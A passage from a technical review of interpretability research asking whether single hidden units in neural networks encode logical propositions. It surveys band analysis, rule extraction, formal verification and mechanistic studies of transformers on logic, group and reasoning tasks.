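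Nalagatla also found that a small neural network, trained to recognise a concept from the whole hidden state, did no better than a weighted sum of the dimensions. Complicated combinations are therefore unnecessary, but the result doesn't favour dimensions over directions, because a weighted sum is itself a direction. A test on artificial data doesn't favour dimensions either, because it showed that features can be read from signs even in superposition. A network had deliberately been made to pack 24 features into 20 dimensions, and signs recovered 23 of them even though their directions overlapped.

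### Making single units meaningful by design

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers whose units are more likely to have clear meanings than those of ordinary transformers. They forced most weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models, so each unit has only a few connections. Spreading a concept over many units uses up these connections, so the constraint favours keeping it in one place. It also makes the original axes special, since rotating them would make most of the zero weights nonzero.

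The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do the task when everything else was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers with the same overall performance. Deleting only the circuit severely harmed performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

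In one task, the model must close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One unit is positive for either kind of opening mark, so it detects that one is present. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the network uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to choose the closing mark. The second unit closely resembles a fully saturated logical cell because each sign excludes one of the two answers. The researchers also traced how the rest of the network uses this unit, an analysis that is missing for the 2021 cells.

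Another circuit shows that a unit can have a clear meaning without being two-valued. The circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. The size of the average indicates how deeply the lists are nested, and a later step turns it into a yes-or-no decision. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, both in this model and in ordinary transformers of similar ability.

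Some units had the same meaning throughout the training text, but others did not. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach to single weights and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, unlike the weights of ordinary transformers. However, Gao and colleagues describe their models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think such models are unlikely to ever match the most capable ones.

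### Tests and predicted outcomes

No single test separates all the possibilities, but copying one unit's value between images may be the most revealing. Suppose a network has only units 1 and 25 in its last hidden layer. If we copy unit 1's value from a partly overlapping image into a disjoint one, both units will be at +1, and the network should answer "green inside red", although neither image shows that. If the network instead had one unit per class, the same kind of copy would rule out every class.

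The table assumes that researchers have removed or jointly changed any duplicate units:

| Test | One two-valued unit per class | Two-valued units read together, such as 1 and 25 | Meaning in directions across units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot a unit's values by class | Two peaks, one of them with a single class | Two peaks, each with several classes | Several peaks or a broad spread |
| Calculate the selectivity index | 1, or much lower if the signs are reversed | Intermediate | Any value, often low |
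| Rotate the activity at random | Two peaks become several | Two peaks become several | Little change |
| Delete one unit | Errors mostly in one class | Predictable confusions between pairs of classes | Small losses in many classes |
| Copy one unit's value from an image of another class | Every class excluded | A predictable answer, sometimes matching neither image | Little effect, or one that the unit's values do not predict |
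| Compare a learned rotation with the original units | Little or no advantage | Little or no advantage | Large advantage |

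## Other networks trained on logical problems

Long before 2021, researchers found hidden units that took a few distinct values and interpreted each value as a proposition. Some of the networks studied had no tanh units, others received only zeros and ones as input, and the most recent are transformers. Comparing them helps separate what training tends to produce from what Belfiore and colleagues built into their own designs.

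### Bands in a network that judges arguments

In their textbook *Connectionism and the Mind* (1991), William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen described a task in which a network receives a short argument and has to identify its form and whether it is valid. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. The 576 arguments use the letters A to D, any of which may be negated, and take four forms:

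| Form | A valid example |
|---|---|
| Modus ponens | If A then B. A. Therefore B. |
| Modus tollens | If A then C. Not C. Therefore not A. |
| Alternative syllogism | D or A. Not D. Therefore A. |
| Disjunctive syllogism | Not both C and D. C. Therefore not D. |

The last two forms also have a version in which the second premise is about the second letter, such as "B or C. Not C. Therefore B."

Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues (1995), in *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands*, trained a network of "value units" on this task. A value unit passes its weighted sum x through a bell curve instead of tanh:

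G(x) = exp(-π(x - μ)²)

The unit's activity is 1 when the sum equals its preferred value μ, 0.46 when the sum is 0.5 away from μ, and 0.04 when it is 1 away. Unlike a tanh unit's activity, it approaches 0 when the sum is far above or far below μ.

According to Berkeley's 1997 conference paper *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?*, the network had 14 inputs, 10 hidden units and 3 outputs. After training, the researchers froze the weights, presented all 576 arguments again and plotted each hidden unit's responses as dots along a line. The dots often gathered into separate bands. The researchers searched each band for "definite features", meaning inputs that had the same value for every argument in the band, or pairs of inputs that always agreed or always differed. They could interpret almost all the bands this way.

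Hidden unit 8 gave the cleanest result:

| Band | Number of arguments | Average activity | Definite feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 192 | 0.03 | The first premise uses "or" |
| B | 192 | 0.11 | The first premise uses "if ... then" |
| C | 192 | 0.82 | The first premise uses "not both" |

A definite feature allows the same kind of inference as an exclusion, because if every argument in band B uses "if ... then", a value in band B rules out "or" and "not both". But this unit has three values, two of them close together, so an observer who recorded only "low" or "high" would confuse "or" with "if ... then". A unit can therefore have a clear meaning without being all-or-nothing.

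Most other units were harder to summarise. Unit 3 had a large band near zero, with 456 arguments and no definite features. Berkeley and colleagues often found such bands and interpreted them as containing the arguments a unit was not sensitive to. Unit 3 also had a band at 0.81 with 12 arguments and one at 0.99 with 86. (These counts add up to 554 instead of 576, so at least one is wrong.) In both upper bands, the conclusion repeats the first letter of the first premise, and the second premise repeats the second letter of the first premise.

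This feature probably puts unit 3 outside the output algebra. The 12 arguments at 0.81 all use "or", so they are alternative syllogisms. Some alternative syllogisms have this arrangement of letters and others have the reverse, but the network must give the same answer for both. The band therefore splits an output class if the invalid arguments came in both versions, as the valid ones did. This is our inference, but it matters because Belfiore and colleagues reported propositions outside the output algebra only in their unpublished second study.

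### Do bands depend on the type of unit?

The bands may result more from the inputs than from the bell curve. The network receives each argument as a string of zeros and ones, two of which encode the connective. These two inputs take only three combinations, so a unit that responds only to them can have only three values, whatever function it uses. The 2021 networks received smoothly varying signals about directions and positions, so this explanation does not apply to them.

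An older example shows that a unit can take a few separate values without a bell-curve activation function. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published it in 1986, and cybertronai's *2-bit distributed-to-local with 1-unit bottleneck* reconstructs it. Four input patterns pass through a single hidden unit with a sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The unit settles at roughly 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, one value per pattern. It needs four different values because the output layer has no other information to distinguish the patterns.

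Berkeley and Cengiz Günay extended the analysis to larger networks of this type in *Conducting Banding Analysis with Trained Networks of Sigmoid Units* (2004). Sigmoid units make the analysis harder because they squeeze large sums together, turning sums of 3 and 4 into 0.95 and 0.98. Plotting the weighted sum instead of the unit's output avoids this problem, a method described in the software manual *Observing Hidden Unit Activations*. The same plot would be useful for the 2021 networks, because two groups of inputs that look identical near +1 may have quite different sums.

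### A rule of inference, or a pattern?

Every valid modus ponens argument put the ten hidden units of the 1995 network into the same combination of bands. Berkeley collected the definite features of these bands and compared them with the textbook rule:

| Condition | Textbook rule | Network |
|---|---|---|
| The first premise uses "if ... then" | yes | yes |
| The second premise repeats the first letter | yes | yes |
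| Both are negated, or neither is | yes | yes |
| The conclusion repeats the second letter | yes | yes |
| Both are negated, or neither is | yes | no |

Berkeley attributes the missing condition to the limited training set, which did not require the network to check it. If the network relied only on the other four conditions, it would classify "If A then B. A. Therefore not B" as valid. Berkeley does not report testing such an argument. A test would help show whether the network relies on those conditions, because definite features show only what the arguments in a band have in common, and the network may respond to something else they share.

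The "rule" is also a test for recognising a valid argument. The network never has to draw a conclusion, since its input includes the conclusion. In *Natural deduction in connectionist systems* (1994), Bechtel trained other networks to construct simple derivations, and they could also construct new ones similar to those in their training. He suggested that this ability may depend on recognising patterns in written symbols, without any encoded rules that operate on internal representations.

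Berkeley went further, arguing that the bands made a prima facie case for calling such networks symbolic. Dawson, who had worked with him on the 1995 network, disagreed. In *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks*, Piercey and Dawson (1999) argued that Berkeley had looked at what the bands represent and ignored how the network combines them.

Their example is a network that answers questions about family trees. It learned 312 questions about six families with identical trees, using six hidden value units. Two of the hidden units identify the family, and the other four narrow down the person. If the question is "Who is Victoria's father?", those four respond as follows:

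| Unit | What its band leaves possible |
|---|---|
| 1 | The answer is not an aunt or uncle |
| 2 | The answer is Victoria's mother or father |
| 3 | The answer is one of Victoria's parents, or the husband or wife of a certain person in the first generation |
| 5 | The answer is male |

Only Victoria's father fits all four descriptions. If the question is about her mother instead, only unit 5 changes band. Piercey and Dawson call this coarse coding, because each unit responds to a broad set of people and the overlap of the sets identifies one person.

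An observer who combines these bands is doing what Belfiore and colleagues call deduction. Units 2 and 5 would be enough here, so they form a conclusive group. Piercey and Dawson present the same procedure as an excellent example of non-symbolic processing. The two sides therefore agree on what the units represent but disagree about whether pooling numerical activity can count as a logical operation. Plots of single units cannot settle that disagreement.

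Piercey and Dawson also say that without unit 0, one of the two family units, the other could not produce the right family name, even when its band corresponds to a single family. Such a result would be good evidence that the network needs both units, but they give no measurements from a test of this.

### Replacing activity with a few values

Engineers who extract rules from networks have a practical reason to check that their simplified description still works. Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995), in *NeuroRule*, trained networks to classify database records. In their main example, a person belongs to Group A in any of three cases:

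- They are under 40 and earn 50,000 to 100,000.
- They are between 40 and 60 and earn 75,000 to 125,000.
- They are 60 or over and earn 25,000 to 75,000.

Everyone else belongs to Group B. The network started with 87 binary inputs, four hidden tanh units and 386 connections. The researchers penalised large weights during training, then removed connections as long as accuracy stayed above 90%. This left 17 connections and three hidden units.

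Next, Lu and colleagues grouped each unit's values into clusters and replaced every value with its cluster's average. The averages were -1, 0 and +1 for the first unit, 0 and +1 for the second, and -1, 0.24 and +1 for the third. The network remained as accurate with these replacements. The averages can be combined in 18 ways, five of which lead to Group A. They summarised these five combinations in three rules, then traced each value back to the inputs that produce it. The resulting rules matched the original definition of Group A.

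This is a gentler version of rounding every value to -1 or +1. When the three units are at -1, 0 and 0.24, the output for Group A is 0.93. Rounding the third unit by its sign, from 0.24 to +1, would lower the output to 0.11, changing the answer and breaking one of the rules.

The third unit also has a veto, since the answer is Group B in all six combinations where that unit is at +1. A veto is more likely here than in the 2021 bar networks because Lu and colleagues had reduced their network to three units.

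Their test shows that the network does not need fine differences in activity, but not that the values formed natural groups. The procedure assigns every value to a cluster, which can be up to 0.6 away, so even a unit with evenly spread values could pass if the spread had little effect on the output layer.

### Proving formulas for every input

If a small network has a limited number of possible inputs, a computer can check a proposition against all of them. Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2022), in *An ASP approach for reasoning on neural networks*, did this with networks trained on the MONK's problems, a set of classification tasks from 1991 about imaginary robots. In the first problem, a robot belongs to the class if its jacket is red or its head and body have the same shape (round, square or octagonal). The network trained on this problem had three hidden units and classified every robot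 correctly.

Giordano and Theseider Dupré translated the weights into a set of logical statements and used a solver to test claims about each unit. The claims concern only "typical" cases, those in which the unit reaches its highest value. They proved one formula for each hidden unit:

| Unit at its highest value | What must be true of the robot |
|---|---|
| h1 | It has a red jacket, or neither its head nor its body is round |
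| h2 | It has a red jacket, or neither its head nor its body is octagonal |
| h3 | Its jacket is not red, or its head or body is square |

Although the paper does not point this out, an observer can deduce from the first two formulas that the robot belongs to the class whenever h1 and h2 are both at their highest value. A robot with a red jacket belongs anyway. If the jacket is not red, the head and body can be neither round nor octagonal, so both must be square, which also puts the robot in the class.

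The deduction fails for a robot with a blue jacket, a round head and a round body. This robot belongs to the class, but h1 cannot be at its highest value. The formulas are one-way statements, like exclusions that work at only one end of a unit's range, so they imply nothing about lower values. The formulas may also be weaker than necessary. For the output unit, Giordano and Theseider Dupré removed alternatives from the correct definition and confirmed that the solver rejected the stricter versions, but they report no such check for the hidden units.

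Their method also includes a rounding test, which limits every hidden and output unit to a fixed number of evenly spaced values. In the coarsest version, each unit is either on or off. Even then, the network for the first problem never accepted a robot that did not belong. The paper does not report whether the network wrongly rejected any robots that did.

Considering only typical cases can hide errors. The network trained on the third MONK's problem sometimes rejected robots that belonged to the class, so with on-off values the solver refuted the claim that typical rejected robots are outside the class. With six possible values, it confirmed the claim, because "typical" then covered only the robots that the network rejected most strongly.

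### Rules from thresholds

Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, turn units into propositions by choosing a threshold for each one. They measure how well a threshold separates a class with a score they call purity:

purity = share of the class at or above the threshold + share of all other inputs below it

A perfect unit has a purity of 2, and a useless one has a purity of 1. If 90% of the class and 15% of other inputs are above the threshold, the purity is 0.90 + 0.85 = 1.75. For each class, the method keeps the units with the highest purity, records which combinations of "above" and "below" occur, and uses a decision tree to condense them into short rules.

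On four small benchmarks, the rules agreed with the original network on 90% to 93% of inputs, and on three of them the rules had fewer than four conditions per clause. But a threshold gives any unit two values, even one whose activity varies smoothly, so the method assumes the first part of the logical-cell hypothesis instead of testing it. Geng and colleagues describe the propositions as "soft switches" that sometimes turn on for the wrong class.

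Agreement between the rules and the network is weaker evidence than the check in NeuroRule, because Lu and colleagues put the simplified values back into the network, whereas Geng and colleagues compare the network's answers with those of a separate set of rules. Geng and colleagues also applied their method to a transformer that identifies emotions in social media posts. They removed keywords from a post to see whether a unit's proposition switched from true to false. This tests what makes the unit respond, but not whether the network uses the unit.

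### When weights can be read as formulas

A researcher can try to interpret a network's weights instead of its units' activity. Rychlik (2018), in *Deductron*, designed a recurrent network for this purpose. Its task is to read an artificial script that shows only the upper halves of the letters X and O, which look like V and an upside-down V. When letters are joined, a reader can tell them apart only by remembering how the run of strokes began.

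Rychlik first wrote an ordinary program for the task and converted it into a network by hand. He then let a computer search for weights of -1, 0 or 1. In this network, a unit is on when its weighted sum is below 1/2. Consider a unit with this sum, where each input is 0 or 1:

x₁ + x₂ - x₃ + 1

The sum is 0 if x₁ and x₂ are 0 and x₃ is 1, and at least 1 otherwise. The unit therefore computes "not x₁ and not x₂ and x₃". A row of weights can be read as a simple conjunction like this whenever the constant equals the number of -1s.

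In some runs, the search found a network that was logically equivalent to the handmade program. In others, some of the weights did not correspond to a conjunction. One unit had weights and a constant that kept it permanently off. Another had this sum:

x₁ - x₂ + x₃ + x₄ - x₅ + 1

The unit is on exactly when there are more 1s among x₂ and x₅ than among x₁, x₃ and x₄. No single conjunction matches this rule, although a longer formula that lists every case would.

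Rychlik also tried to force the weights into the readable form by fixing each constant at the number of -1s, but this made the search significantly less successful. Readable formulas were only one possible outcome of training, even though the network was designed for logic and its weights were restricted to three values.

In another task, a network must compute "x and y" for every pair of its inputs at once. According to *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, training often produces weights with only two values, distributed among the connections apparently at random. Each unit must then respond to many pairs, so although the weights are discrete, no unit stands for one particular "and". Each "and" is instead spread over many units. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies the same problem, relates such circuits to a network's limited number of weights and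 nonlinear units.

### Waves and subsets in group operations

Some of the most detailed disputes about hidden units concern networks trained on groups. A mathematical group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as rotations of a clock hand or rearrangements of five objects. The network receives two operations and must identify the single operation that has the same effect as performing both.

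Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied addition on a clock with 113 hours in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Their small transformer represented each number by waves of a few frequencies and added numbers by combining the waves, much like adding two angles. Performance collapsed when they deleted the waves used in their explanation, but deleting the others did no harm. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda extended this account to other mathematical groups in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). They proposed that networks represent each operation as a matrix and in effect multiply the matrices. For clock arithmetic, these matrices are rotations, which correspond to the waves in the earlier paper.

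In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on the 120 rearrangements of five objects. They found units that depended on cosets, which are equal-sized subsets of a group. For example, the 24 rearrangements that move object 5 to position 2 form a coset. Membership of such a coset is a simple proposition about where an object goes.

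A simplified unit shows how this can work. Suppose the first rearrangement moves object 5 to position 3, which adds 3 to the unit's sum. The second moves whatever is in position 1 to position 2, which subtracts 1. The sum is 2, and object 5 does not end up in position 2 because positions 3 and 1 do not match. If the second rearrangement had moved the object in position 3 to position 2, the sum would have been 3 - 3 = 0.

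With a ReLU, any positive value of this unit excludes 24 of the 120 possible answers. A value of zero excludes nothing, because the ReLU also turns negative sums into zero. The unit works like a logical cell that is informative at only one end, except that its positive values are graded. Its proposition also belongs to the output algebra.

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) explains how the matrices and the subsets in these two accounts describe the same structure. The explanation uses sets of vectors that the matrices shuffle among themselves. For five objects, one such set is five vectors pointing to the corners of a regular shape in four dimensions. Each rearrangement of the objects shuffles the corners, and "corner 5 moves to corner 2" is the same proposition as membership of the coset described above.

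Wu and colleagues also converted their explanation into a mathematical proof of each network's accuracy. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on five objects. The explanation may still hold for the others, because a proof can be too loose to give a useful guarantee. Such a proof is a stricter test of an explanation than finding units that look interpretable.

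McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that units trained on clock arithmetic respond to "approximate cosets", sets of numbers that are nearly evenly spaced around the clock. The cosets are only approximate when the clock has 113 hours, because 113 is prime and the group has no useful subgroups. A wave is high near each of its crests, so the same unit can look like a smooth wave in one plot and like a rough test of membership in another. The bar networks on a circle contained a similar mixture of waves and sharp divisions.

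### Logical reasoning in transformers

A transformer has more places where a proposition might be encoded. Its attention heads copy information from one token's position to another. The feed-forward layers between them have hidden units that each apply a nonlinear function, much like the units in the networks described so far. Both kinds of component add their results to the hidden state, and a direction in that state may also encode a proposition.

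*Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest match to logical cells, found in a small transformer that decides whether logical formulas can be true. Each formula is a list of conditions such as "x or not y", and it can be true if some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies all of them. The transformer's first layer identifies the conditions. In the second layer, hidden units of the feed-forward layer respond when particular choices satisfy the formula.

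If such a unit is reliable, a high value rules out the answer "unsatisfiable", because one successful choice is enough, but a low value rules out neither answer, since another choice might succeed. The network thus checks whether a successful choice exists by evaluating many cases in parallel. To test their interpretation, Palumbo and colleagues replaced parts of the network with the simple functions they had inferred and checked that the output stayed nearly the same.

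*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer that finds paths through trees and represents the intermediate steps in its hidden states. The network receives a list of connections, a starting point and a goal, and must output the path from the start to the goal. It works backwards from the goal. In each layer, an attention head looks up the point that leads to the current one and copies it to the position where the network will make its next prediction. For longer paths, the network works out several segments at other token positions and joins them.

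Brinkmann and colleagues used linear readouts to recover the intermediate points from the hidden states. When they disrupted or replaced the relevant activity, the network's predictions changed as they expected from their explanation. The propositions have the form "this point leads to that one", and the network reaches its answer by chaining them rather than by elimination.

*A Implies B* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) studies general language models rather than specially trained networks. A typical problem gives two rules, that A or B implies C and that D implies E. It then states that A is true, B is false and D is true, and asks whether C is true. The model has to find the first rule, ignore the second, and identify A as the relevant fact. In Mistral-7B and two Gemma 2 models, the researchers found four groups of attention heads, which respectively locate the relevant rule, pass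 on information about it, process the facts, and select the answer.

Hong and colleagues ran the causal test on pairs of problems that differed in the question. They copied the output of selected heads from one problem into the other and measured how far the answer shifted towards the first problem's answer. The results show which heads carry the intermediate information, but each head's output is a long list of numbers, and the test does not show that any single number stands for "the first rule is relevant".

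In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), Li, Guo and Andreas trained language models to follow a sequence of rearrangements and report the final order of the objects. Some of the models first computed whether the combined rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. Half of all possible rearrangements take an even number, so this excluded half the possible answers. These models then used a slower procedure to choose among the rest.

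The researchers could read evenness from the hidden state with a linear readout, so the proposition is encoded as a direction in that state. They also copied activity between sequences to trace how the models combined the steps. Models that relied on this shortcut tended to generalise less well than those that used only the slower procedure, even though the shortcut is useful for ruling out some possibilities.

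Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) studied chains of assignments in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* A short program might set *a* to 5, *b* to *a* and *c* to *b*, and the transformer then had to give the value of *c*. Early in training, the transformer relied on a shortcut that favoured assignments near the start of the program. It later learned to follow chains of up to four steps. Interchange interventions showed that attention heads passed the intermediate results between token positions, using the hidden states as a kind of memory.

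In a much larger model, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic changed an intermediate proposition directly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers trained a second network to break the model's activity into features, each with its own direction, and found a group of features for Texas. When they suppressed these and activated the features for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The model therefore used the intermediate step, but represented it with a group of learned directions.
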